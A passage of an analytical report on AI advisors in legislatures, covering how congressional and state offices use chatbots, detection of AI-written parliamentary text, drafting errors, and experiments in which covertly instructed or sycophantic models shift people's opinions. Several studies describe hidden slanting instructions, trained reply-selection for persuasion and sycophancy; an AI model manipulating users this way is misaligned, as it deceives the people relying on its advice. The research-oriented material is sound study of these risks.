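The evidence on human advisors suggests that AI advisors are more likely to affect which bills an office produces than how its member votes. Aides seem to influence legislation most when they research and draft it, and an AI advisor can do much of that work. Aides seem to have the least influence on partisan conflict, and there is no obvious reason why an AI advisor would be better at overcoming pressure from party and voters.

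The estimates for aides also suggest limits to what an AI advisor could add. Kao and Ji found that effective aides and effective members need each other, and that neither can easily make up for the other's weakness. They used the same type of formula as Hall and Deardorff, with a value of ρ of about 0.13 for members and their teams. If a member and her team start out equally productive, doubling the team's productivity would raise the office's output by a factor of

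((2^0.13 + 1) / 2)^(1/0.13) ≈ 1.43.

If an AI advisor made aides twice as productive, a member would therefore produce only about 43 per cent more bills, unless the advisor also helped with her own part of the work. This assumes that AI help combines with a member's efforts in the same way as an aide's work, which nobody has established.

A member has less reason to count on loyalty from an AI advisor than from an aide. She hires aides who share her aims, and their future jobs depend partly on her success, so she has some reason to trust them with work she can't check. But McCrain found that aides plan their careers partly with later lobbying jobs in mind, which could make them reluctant to offend a future employer. An AI advisor won't have this career incentive, but its supplier has other customers and its own interest in legislation. An office also has much less choice among AI systems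 than among job applicants, and it can't choose a system for its years of work on the member's cause.

A member can ask an aide where a figure came from, whom she spoke to and why she dropped an option. If the answers are poor, the member can ask a colleague about the aide or dismiss her. The member can also question a chatbot, but its explanation may not reflect how it produced the advice. If the member stops using it, the supplier will still provide the same system to everyone else. An aide influences an office's output only while she works there, but a supplier can update a model in hundreds of offices on the same day.

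An aide usually serves one office, so her mistakes don't necessarily affect others. Suppose the aides in all 435 House offices misjudge public support for a policy by about 20 percentage points, and each is as likely to be too high as too low. Their errors would mostly cancel, and the average estimate across the House would typically be off by about one point. If every office relied on one model whose estimate was 20 points too low, the average would be off by 20 points.

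Human aides' errors aren't independent either. Nine in ten of those surveyed made the same kind of mistake about background checks, though no common supplier was advising them. They may have heard from the same groups or paid most attention to the same kinds of people. An AI advisor used in every office could correct that mistake in all of them at once if it reported opinion surveys accurately, but it could reinforce the mistake if it learned from the same groups.

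## What legislators and their staff use AI for

The influence of AI advisors depends on how much offices use them for research and drafting. Most congressional aides can now use a chatbot at work. It is harder to find out what they use it for, because researchers can test only the text that legislatures publish, and advice mostly stays in private memos and conversations.

### Approved tools in Congress

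The House approved ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, for limited use in June 2023. John Clocker, the House's deputy chief administrative officer, thought such tools were suited to proofreading, summarizing and writing first drafts of memos, letters and press releases, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers wrestle with congressional use of AI amid rising risk of deepfakes* (2024). The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reports that House aides are now also allowed to use Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

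The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and The Washington Post found in August 2026 that roughly half were in use. Those 3,000 licences would cover about a third of House aides, based on Landgrave's count of about 20 per member. That share is a poor measure of how many aides use AI, since someone with a licence may seldom open Copilot. Many aides also use other tools, partly because Copilot refuses some political requests. One former senior aide told the Post that his office had subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude, and staff used them however they liked.

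The Senate moved more slowly. In 2023 it allowed three chatbots, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. In March 2026 the Senate sergeant at arms' chief information officer approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for use with official Senate data. 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* includes the full memo. The memo offers every Senate employee free access to Copilot and a free licence for one of the other two. It recommends Copilot for drafting, summaries, talking points, briefing material, research and analysis.

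Permission to use official data means an aide can now show the chatbot an unpublished bill or an internal memo and ask how to improve it, so the answer can affect the office's plans at an early stage. Copilot has access only to what the aide puts in the prompt and does not search Senate email or shared folders by itself. The Senate has not approved Claude, and McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices may not use any of the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI safety.

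What Congress pays for AI chatbots is unclear. Several AI developers sell federal agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1 or less, but FedScoop could not establish whether Congress gets similar terms. If it does, the chatbots are an information subsidy. POPVOX's *expenditure trend scan* found no identifiable payments to OpenAI or Anthropic in the Senate spending data it examined, but POPVOX warns that those data may not show such vendors.

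### What congressional offices do with AI

In the summer of 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill. The accompanying summary began with garbled text from a chat window, including the words "Claude responded". This shows that a chatbot helped with the summary, but not whether it helped with the amendment. Luna was untroubled and said that most staff use AI.

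The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and aides, and some described using AI for policy work. A Republican aide uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. His subcommittee has used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write members' questions for the witnesses. While working on a housing bill that later passed, Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying family homes.

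Suggesting witnesses helps set a committee's agenda, because witnesses tell its members which problems are urgent and which remedies exist. For a hearing on ambulance closures, a model might suggest the ambulance operators' association and two professors who have published on grants, but no one who could explain the relevant insurance rule. A committee aide working from her own contacts might leave out the same expertise, and nobody has compared witness lists made with and without AI.

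Much of the other use has little to do with policy. Sydney Broome, press secretary to the Louisiana Democrat Cleo Fields, asks Claude for the names and contact details of local reporters, and estimates that AI saves her three or four hours a week. Another aide had Claude use years of his text messages to build a database of every reporter he had dealt with.

Some offices have built their own tools. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) describes a program that Zachary Florman, a Democratic communications director, built to track action on the House floor. NOTUS's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill are learning to love AI* (2026) reports that the office of Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, has a bot that holds everything he has published, so aides can check his positions.

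The Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, uses an AI tool called "Byrd Bot" to search documents and draft legislation. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that the group used it on a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. The plan relies on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of 60 votes, provided that each provision affects the budget. A tool that checks proposals against that rule can influence which ones survive and suggest ways to rewrite those that would otherwise fail.

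Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, spoke to more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who don't use AI or have rarely used it, including the chairs of the Senate's Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees. Other members rely on it heavily. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, said, "I use it for everything!"

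Members who avoid chatbots may still receive chatbot advice through their staff. Fields does not use AI, though his press secretary does. When an aide puts a chatbot's answer into a memo, the member may not know where it came from, and the aide may have cut any warning that the answer was uncertain. Members' own habits are therefore a poor guide to how much their offices rely on AI.

### State legislatures

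In surveys of legislative staff by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), 20 per cent of respondents said they used generative AI at work in 2024 and 44 per cent said so in 2025, according to Route Fifty's *State officials should use ‘safety goggles’ when implementing AI, Minnesota official says* (2025). NCSL (2024) lists citations, writing, talking points and summaries of bill reports among the uses of ChatGPT.

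The survey is small. The 2024 figure comes from 79 responses in 40 states, so it represents about 16 people. In both years, 16 respondents said their office had an AI policy, but McNally reports in *A State of the Art Welcome* that their share rose from 20 to 23.5 per cent, which implies about 68 responses in 2025. The 2025 figure of 44 per cent would then represent about 30 people. A rise from 16 of 79 to 30 of 68 would be unlikely to occur by chance in random samples, but these respondents were volunteers, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. However, NCSL's Will Clark thinks the true figure is higher, because some staff won't admit to using AI.

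During the 2025 session, staff of both parties in the Iowa House used the same tool, Legible, to analyse bills and keep track of more than 2,000 of them. Legible, which was built for legislatures, also let them ask questions about a bill's text. A tool that answers questions about an existing bill has less chance to leave out other policies than one that people ask for ideas. Minnesota's legislature has used ChatGPT to help translate documents, with human translators checking the results.

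Idaho's Legislative Services Office teaches staff with a worked example in which they summarise public funding for a treatment centre. Staff ask an AI model to find the relevant part of a spending bill, compare it with the budget book and write one page. They then check every figure by hand. This catches wrong numbers, but it won't necessarily reveal that the page should have covered something else.

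### How AI-text detectors work and err

Surveys depend on honest answers, so some researchers look for AI-written text in the documents themselves. In several studies cited by Suvanto and colleagues, people did little better than chance at recognising it. A program can do better because it counts small differences in wording across a whole passage.

Suvanto and colleagues began with 1,400 texts each from the British and Swedish parliaments, all from before ChatGPT. A language model summarised each text, and a model then wrote a new version from the summary alone, roughly as an aide might turn notes into a draft. The researchers split the human and AI texts into paragraphs and used these to train a detector of AI-written text for each language.

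Their detector gives a paragraph the score

s = α + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where each f is a count of a particular word or pair of words, each w is the weight of that word or pair, and α is a constant. A score of zero or more means AI, and a negative score means a human. Each weight starts at

(c₁ − c₀) / (c₁ + c₀),

where c₁ and c₀ are the numbers of times the word appears in the AI and human texts. A word that appears 30 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human ones therefore starts at 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes.

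The result depends on more than one word. The British AI texts tended to use "United Kingdom" where people wrote "UK", but changing that phrase in one AI-written paragraph lowered its score only from 13.6 to 8.8. Replacing several more words lowered it to 2.9, still on the AI side. When the researchers asked Gemini to make the paragraph sound more human, some of its versions scored just below zero, so a determined writer can escape detection.

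In tests, the detectors correctly classified 95 per cent of British paragraphs and 97 per cent of Swedish ones. They wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of the human-written British paragraphs as AI-written, and 4.3 per cent of the Swedish ones. If one flagged paragraph is enough to count a text as containing AI writing, longer texts are more likely to be counted wrongly. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one paragraph in 500 would flag about 2.4 per cent of human-written texts of 12 paragraphs. The researchers therefore ignored short paragraphs and low-confidence scores. They also scored each text as a whole, which produces very few false alarms but can miss a text with only one AI-written paragraph.

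| British texts | At least one paragraph flagged | Whole text flagged | Swedish texts | At least one paragraph flagged | Whole text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.4% | 0.1% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 3.5% | 0.1% | 2021–22 | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 2023 | 4.4% | 0.1% | 2022–23 | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 6.1% | 0.3% | 2023–24 | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| 2025 | 8.1% | 0.2% | 2024–25 | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| 2026, to April | 15.5% | 2.1% | 2025–26, to April | 9.4% | 6.5% |

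The detector flagged 3.5 per cent of British texts from 2022 and 15 per cent from 2026. Most of the 2022 flags were probably false alarms, because ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year and the detector also flagged 2.4 per cent of texts from 2021. If false alarms stayed at that rate, about 13 per cent of the 2026 texts contained AI writing. That estimate would be too high if official style had changed since the detector's training texts were written, between 2014 and 2020.

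The British documents are written statements to Parliament, although Suvanto and colleagues call them motions. Ministers make these statements to announce government business, typically with civil servants' help, so the British figures are weak evidence about ordinary legislators. The Swedish documents are better evidence because they are motions in which members of parliament propose policies. The two measures are also close together in Sweden, which suggests that AI wrote or heavily edited most of the flagged motions. Suvanto and colleagues left out motions shorter than 2,000 characters, which were more than half of the recent ones. None of the texts in either country included a disclosure of AI use.

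### AI text in the Congressional Record

For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Nicholas Decker ran the whole Congressional Record and every bill since January 2023 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. AI had written a quarter of the documents submitted to the Record in the most recent three months. About 3 per cent of floor speeches were largely AI-written, as were 26 per cent of extensions of remarks, the part of the Record where members insert congratulations, tributes and commentary without having to deliver them aloud. Counting speeches written with some AI help almost doubled apparent use.

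Pangram's makers emphasise avoiding false positives, though one reader of the essay doubted that any detector could avoid them entirely. False positives alone are unlikely to explain why extensions of remarks were flagged at almost nine times the rate of floor speeches. Offices seem to use AI most for routine text that has little effect on policy.

Decker also asked Claude to rate the texts on five political scales, including economic and social policy. Within both parties, AI-written text in the Record was more socially progressive than other text, by about 30 per cent of the gap between the parties. The difference remained after he accounted for each member's ideology. He found a smaller difference among bills, but it seemed to come from resolutions rather than substantive legislation. Resolutions often express an opinion or honour someone.

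He doubts that AI changed anyone's politics. The models may write in a more progressive style, and offices choose which texts to write with AI. If an office used a chatbot for a tribute to a women's shelter but not for a speech on border security, its AI text would look more progressive even if the chatbot had no effect. Claude's ratings may also respond to phrasing that language models favour. A fairer comparison would give aides the same subject and facts and let a randomly chosen half use AI.

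The lack of change in substantive bills is reassuring only about large changes. Scales this broad would probably miss the difference between an ambulance grant that pays by distance and one that pays by the number of trips, though the two would favour different companies. The House's drafting lawyers also rewrite many bills before members introduce them, so the detector can miss a bill that began as a chatbot's idea.

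Members who used more AI did not introduce more bills once Decker controlled for their earlier productivity. Aides contribute a lot to the number of bills, so AI might have increased that number if it did the same work. It may not have risen because offices are saving time on tributes and mail instead, or because they still have to wait for the drafting lawyers. The POPVOX Foundation objected in a comment that bill counts don't measure oversight, the quality of legislation or help for constituents, where AI could have real effects.

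Decker found no evidence that aides who change offices take their AI use with them, after correcting an error in his analysis. He had first reported that they did, using a test inspired by Kao and Ji's study of aides, but he had not properly removed the general rise in AI use. When use is rising everywhere, an office will usually show more of it after a new aide arrives, even if that aide doesn't use AI. He withdrew the original result, although the essay's introduction still includes it.

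### Errors in AI-drafted bills

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel sees drafts that never reach the public record. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico report that drew on interviews with eight current and former officials familiar with the office. Four congressional aides involved in drafting also told Politico that using AI is becoming routine in the House. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* lists wrong terms and incorrect citations among the errors in AI-generated drafts.

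Some errors would change the policy. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, gave the example of whether money should be a "tax credit, tax deduction, tax exclusion or a grant", as TaxProf Blog reports. If the aide working on ambulance closures asks a chatbot for a bill that gives rural services financial help, it might draft an ordinary income tax credit. That would help private companies that owe tax, but a county service or charity that owes no income tax would get nothing, even though it might be the one about to close. A lawyer who asked whom the aide wanted to help would find the problem, but the office's "formatting only" track includes no such review.

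The lawyers have little time for these conversations. In 2023–2024 the office prepared almost 52,000 bills and amendments, which would be about 333 a year for each of its 78 current attorneys. If one draft in ten needed two extra hours of repair, the office would lose about 5,200 hours a year, the work of two or three lawyers. Nobody has published actual figures for these repairs, and we can't tell from the officials' accounts whether AI drafts are worse than those that rushed aides and lobbyists wrote before.

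TaxProf Blog blames the way offices use AI more than the technology. When a chatbot is the only step between an idea and a draft, nobody first questions the policy the way Ward Hussey once did with tax bills. An aide could instead use the chatbot to raise questions before drafting, such as which ambulance services would gain nothing from a tax credit. She would then bring the lawyers a clearer plan, perhaps without a draft.

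### Which tasks could affect policy

The uses of AI that researchers know most about have the least effect on policy. Researchers can count AI-written tributes because Congress publishes them, but they cannot see when an aide asks AI for five ways to save rural ambulance services. The table rates each task by how much it could affect a legislature's agenda, framing of issues and votes. The ratings are judgements based on how each task works, since nobody has measured these effects in a legislature.

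| Task | Agenda | Framing | Votes | Evidence that offices use AI for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking bills, schedules and contacts | Low | Low | Low | Good for a few named tools, such as Legible in Iowa |
| Writing tributes, speeches and press releases | Low | Medium, mostly for the public | Low | Strong for published texts, from detectors |
| Sorting and answering constituents' mail | Medium, if AI summarises what voters want | Medium | Low to medium | Aides' accounts, with no count |
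| Summarising bills, reports and testimony | Low | High | Medium, if the member reads nothing else | Surveys and users' accounts |
| Researching problems and comparing options | High | High | Medium on little-known issues | Individual accounts |
| Choosing witnesses and writing hearing questions | High | High | Low | One aide's account of one subcommittee |
| Drafting bills and amendments | High | High | Low, except where the text wins or loses support | Several officials' and aides' accounts, with no reliable count |
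| Recommending how to vote | Low | Medium | High | Very little |

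## Does AI advice change its users' decisions?

Researchers have run large experiments on how AI advice changes ordinary people's opinions and choices. The clearest effects come from steered models, those instructed or trained to favour one side of an issue.

### Slanted advice on unfamiliar issues

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats online and gave them two tasks that resemble an aide's work. Participants discussed each task with GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the model liberal for some participants, conservative for others and neutral for the rest. Participants knew they would be using an AI, but not that it might be slanted.

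In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure issues before and after talking to the model. One was an issue conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than a standard marriage, and the other was one liberals tend to support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. About four in five participants began by asking what the topic was, as an aide new to the subject might.

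The slanted models changed opinions in both parties. On the conservative issues, Democrats' odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction were about 2.7 times as high with the conservative model as with the neutral one. The liberal model reduced support for them among both Democrats and Republicans. On the liberal issues, the conservative model reduced support in both parties, but the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral model had moved both parties in the liberal direction, which may have left little room for a further shift.

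In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover city funds among four areas. They showed the model a first plan, discussed it and then made a final one. The table gives the average change, as a percentage of the budget, for participants whose model leaned against their own party.

| Area | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
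| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Between their first and last plans, both groups moved about 8 per cent of the money towards areas that the other party usually favours. Some people also changed their plans after talking to the neutral model. Four of the eight changes were clearly different from those in the neutral group.

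Of the participants with a slanted model, 54 per cent recognised it as biased, but they were not measurably less influenced by it than the others. People who said they knew more than most about AI seemed to resist somewhat better, but only in a few comparisons, most clearly among Democrats discussing the conservative issues. Both findings are tentative because the researchers could not randomly assign knowledge or awareness of the bias, and the groups were small enough that a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

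The slanted models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but framed the budget differently. The conservative model's responses emphasized security and veterans' sacrifices more, while the liberal model's emphasized fairness and equality more. An aide who checked only for false statements or loaded language could therefore miss the slant.

### Models that nobody steers

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, asked whether a model can change opinions without being told to take a side. An earlier version of their paper reported that it can, with shifts of up to five percentage points in conversations meant only to inform. The latest version reaches a different conclusion, based on an experiment with 1,523 Americans for which the researchers registered their hypotheses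 and analysis in advance.

Each participant supported or opposed four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, the researchers randomly assigned whether the participant would first talk with a chatbot for three minutes. They had already used survey questions to find models that leaned left or right on each subject. In some conversations, such a model had hidden instructions to argue its side. In others, its instructions were only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

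The conversations moved people an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's measured position. This average combines unsteered models, whose effect of −0.2 points was indistinguishable from zero, with steered models, whose effect was 10.6 points larger. The experiment included more unsteered conversations by design, so the average partly reflects that mix and does not describe any one chatbot.

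Comparing unsteered models that leaned right with those that leaned left gave an odds ratio of 0.98, where 1 means no effect, with a plausible range of 0.82 to 1.17. That range excludes the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

However, the unsteered models may hardly have leaned in conversation. Conversations with steered models ended on the model's assigned side 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for unsteered models. A model that picks the liberal answer in a survey may still give a balanced account when someone asks about a tax proposal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a leaning measured in surveys doesn't automatically reach users, but weaker evidence about a model whose ordinary answers favour one side.

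Aldahoul and colleagues' results suggest that, on familiar issues, a model's ordinary leanings are not enough to change users' minds, and someone has to steer the model first. The risk of quiet capture would then depend more on who controls the model's instructions and training, and less on a legislature drifting unintentionally towards the model's leanings. Little steering may be needed, since a mild instruction that users never saw was enough to change their minds.

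AI advice could have a different effect on unfamiliar issues. Most Americans already have an opinion on guns and taxes, but few have one on the Lacey Act, and much of a legislature's work is closer to the Lacey Act than to gun control. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, even the neutral model seemed to move people on the liberal issues, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the shift came from the conversation. Both experiments also gave people a fixed proposal or list of budget areas, so neither could detect the effect of an option that the model left out.

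### How far a steered model can move opinion

Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how well models persuade people when researchers instruct them to. In the first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, in Science), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group. Among people who initially disagreed, the average was 15.2 points.

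Conversation with an AI model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. The researchers tested eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, and the most persuasive was offering many facts and much evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the person added less than half a point on average, so a steered advisor would not need personal information about each legislator to be effective.

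More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. But the errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. One model explicitly told to make up information was no more persuasive than the same model without that instruction, and false claims were not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A steered advisor could therefore persuade with true facts that all favour one side, which fact-checking would not prevent. Gandy expected information subsidies to work this way.

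Small models can be persuasive too. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had it choose every reply in the conversation. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. A vendor that builds a legislative tool on someone else's model could use the same method.

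In the second study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, 2,306 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. Smithsonian magazine reports that Trump supporters who talked with a model favouring Harris moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, while Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland the shifts averaged about ten points. The largest shift came in another American experiment with 500 people on a specific issue rather than a candidate, according to Smithsonian magazine and Scientific American.

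Nature Asia points out that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. That might have made them more careful, or led them to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. An aide using a steered advisor would have no such warning. The models also made more false claims when they argued for right-wing positions. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) suggest that persuasion can exploit gaps in what models know, even when they are instructed to be truthful.

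### Slanted suggestions while writing

Aides often use AI to help them write rather than to discuss an issue. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on this use, in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that tended to suggest arguments for one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to an opinion survey afterwards.

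*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 2,582 people, that tested whether slanted writing suggestions change opinions on subjects such as the death penalty. Opinions moved towards the assistant's side by almost half a point on a five-point scale, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Even people who accepted none of the suggested text changed their views. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were slanted, and warning them before or after the task did not reduce the effect.

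These results should worry an office that uses AI only for drafting. An aide may delete a suggested sentence about the cost of ambulance grants and still think more about cost afterward. A supervisor who compared the finished memo with the AI's suggestions would find little or no copied text.

Suggestions also affect which ideas a writer considers. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but the ideas they were judging came from a slanted assistant. The paper compares this to agenda setting by news organisations. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, and its assistant was much more slanted than an ordinary office tool would be. But it describes a plausible way for an aide to agree with every line of her memo even though someone else determined which ideas she considered.

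### When advice leaves choices alone

Two studies from 2026 measured choices instead of political opinions, and neither found that AI pushed people towards extremes or changed their choices in the way many researchers had feared. Conlon and Schwardmann gave each of 1,500 people ten of 30 tasks, which included investing money, forecasting share prices, sharing money with a stranger and judging public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after a chat with an ordinary AI, or after a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

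The ordinary AI was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's first leaning than against it. Yet users who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. Suppose that, without the chat, aides who leaned towards large ambulance grants would recommend $70 million on average, aides who leaned towards small ones would recommend $30 million, and the standard deviation of all their recommendations would be $25 million. An effect of this size would reduce the gap from $40 million to $34.5 million.

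The AI seems to have given people enough new information to outweigh its flattery. It made them slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but still left them no further apart than having no chat did. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82 per cent had expected the AI to drive people apart.

This finding counts against the idea, as in Egorov and Sonin's model of flattering advice, that AI will mostly confirm what members already think. It is less reassuring about capture, because an advisor that brings opposing offices closer together could improve decisions if its information is good, but could also draw them towards its supplier's preferred position if it is steered. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test that kind of steering, since they steered the AI only towards agreeing with each user.

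Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied a decision about real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without discussing it. Of the 572 participants, about 420 made the donation decision and the rest gave advice.

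Participants thought the AI much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. But they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful effect, since the reported figures are compatible with AI advice lowering the average by up to about £10 or raising it by up to about £1, compared with no advice.

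The AI had no instructions to favour larger or smaller donations. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. But when the researchers asked the model directly how it would divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, whereas in conversation it accommodated the user. Because the AI and human advisors gave similar advice, which led to similar donations, the study doesn't show whether people would resist an AI that pressed for a particular sum. Like Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, it shows that a model's answer to a direct question can be a poor predictor of the advice it gives.

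Models can affect behaviour when instructed to. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) assigned people to talk with AI models about eight political issues, each tied to a real British petition and the organisation behind it. The study reports that AI can persuade people to act as well as change their survey answers. Its second experiment gave the models hidden instructions for eight ways of turning persuasion into action. These results are compatible with those of the donation study, because the AI was given a goal only in the petition study.

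### Why legislators and aides might react differently

Searches have found no experiment that gave AI advice to sitting legislators or their staff and measured its effect on their decisions. The studies closest to a legislature, by Lucau and Voicu and by AlgorithmWatch, tested only the advice itself. The figures from ordinary people are therefore only a rough guide to the effect on legislators, which could be larger or smaller.

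Legislators know more about politics than most people and have firmer views on prominent issues. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, participants changed their views less when the model argued against their own party. But the researchers had expected no difference, and their pilot study had suggested the opposite, so the result needs repeating. Interest in politics and a varied news diet made no clear difference to how much participants' views changed. Few participants were probably as well informed as a legislator, but this finding gives little support to the idea that political knowledge alone protects people from being persuaded.

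On an obscure subject, a generalist aide may start with little more knowledge than Fisher and colleagues' participants, but other people check her work. A lobbyist, a committee aide or a member of the other party may supply facts that the AI omitted, whereas participants in these experiments heard mainly from one chatbot and had to decide within minutes. Carelessness could also damage her reputation, a risk that survey participants don't face.

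Other differences could make aides easier to influence. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would have long, fact-filled political conversations unless researchers paid them. For an aide, such conversations are part of the job. She might have several a day with the same advisor, and no study has measured the cumulative effect of repeated conversations.

Most AI advice would also reach a member through an aide, which should weaken its effect on votes. Suppose a steered model makes an aide 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a bill, and her recommendation raises the member's chance of voting for it by 20 points. The model then raises that chance by only 2 points (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02). But an omission, such as the missing insurance rule, can reach the member undiminished.

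### A trial with legislative aides

Officials have taken part in experiments on how they use evidence. Pereira and Zelizer (2026), in *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, surveyed 3,521 local politicians and gave a random group of them a course on using evidence. The course improved their statistical knowledge and made them willing to pay more for evidence, though political pressures still affected how they used it. In an earlier experiment by Zelizer, briefings written by humans changed which bills legislators cosponsored.

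A trial of AI advice could recruit aides through a similar course on using AI at work. Each aide would write four short memos for a fictional member, each on a different little-known problem, such as rural ambulance closures. She would write one with her usual sources and no AI, one with an unsteered model, and two with models steered towards opposite sides. A computer would decide which problem she worked on under each condition. Comparing the first two memos would show how ordinary AI advice affects what aides write. Comparing the last two would show how much someone who controls the model could change it.

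The steered models should omit options as well as argue, because experiments so far have mostly tested argument. For the ambulance problem, one model could leave out the insurance rule and the other grants. Researchers who didn't know which advisor an aide had used would record which options her memo mentioned, how it described them, how much money it proposed and what it recommended.

The number of aides needed depends mostly on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose each aide writes one memo with each of two advisors, and half the memos written with the first advisor mention the insurance rule. The table shows roughly how many aides the trial would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a lower share with the second.

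| Share mentioning the rule with the other advisor | Aides needed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 60 |
| 35% | 170 |
| 40% | 390 |
| 45% | 1,570 |

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed 101 senior congressional aides. A trial of that size could detect a difference of about 20 percentage points, which is a plausible effect for an omission but much larger than most of the shifts in opinion described above. Detecting smaller effects would require recruiting aides from many state legislatures.

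In a second stage, serving or former legislators would read the memos and choose what to do. Half would also receive a brief from an interest group that knew about the missing option. Their choices would show how much of the advisor's influence passes from aide to member, and how much of it an opponent can undo. Asking the aides about the same problems a month later would show whether the advice had a lasting effect on their views.

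Aides would have to consent beforehand to the possibility that some advisors are slanted, and the researchers would tell them afterwards which ones were. That warning could make aides more careful than they are at work, so the trial might understate the effect. A later stage could follow aides' real work for several months, but it should only compare using unsteered models with using no AI. Secretly steering advice on actual bills would cause the harm the trial is meant to study.

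## Who can steer the model, and could a legislature tell?

Models seem to change opinions mainly when someone has steered them, so the danger to a legislature depends on who can steer the model its aides use and whether anyone there would notice. Several organisations usually share that control. In the US House, aides can use Copilot, a Microsoft product that runs largely on OpenAI's models, and the House can set its own limits. AlgorithmWatch describes a similar arrangement behind Redbox, a chatbot for British officials that the consulting firm Accenture helped build on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

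A slanted answer doesn't prove that anyone deliberately slanted it, because slant can also arise by accident from the training data, the wording of a question or a side effect of training. A company's motive and opportunity to steer its model give legislators reason to suspect steering but don't show that it happened.

### From training data to the answer

The table follows an answer from its origins to the aide's screen, using the example of a memo on rural ambulance closures.

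| What shapes the answer | Who controls it | What it could change in the memo | What the aide could see |
|---|---|---|---|
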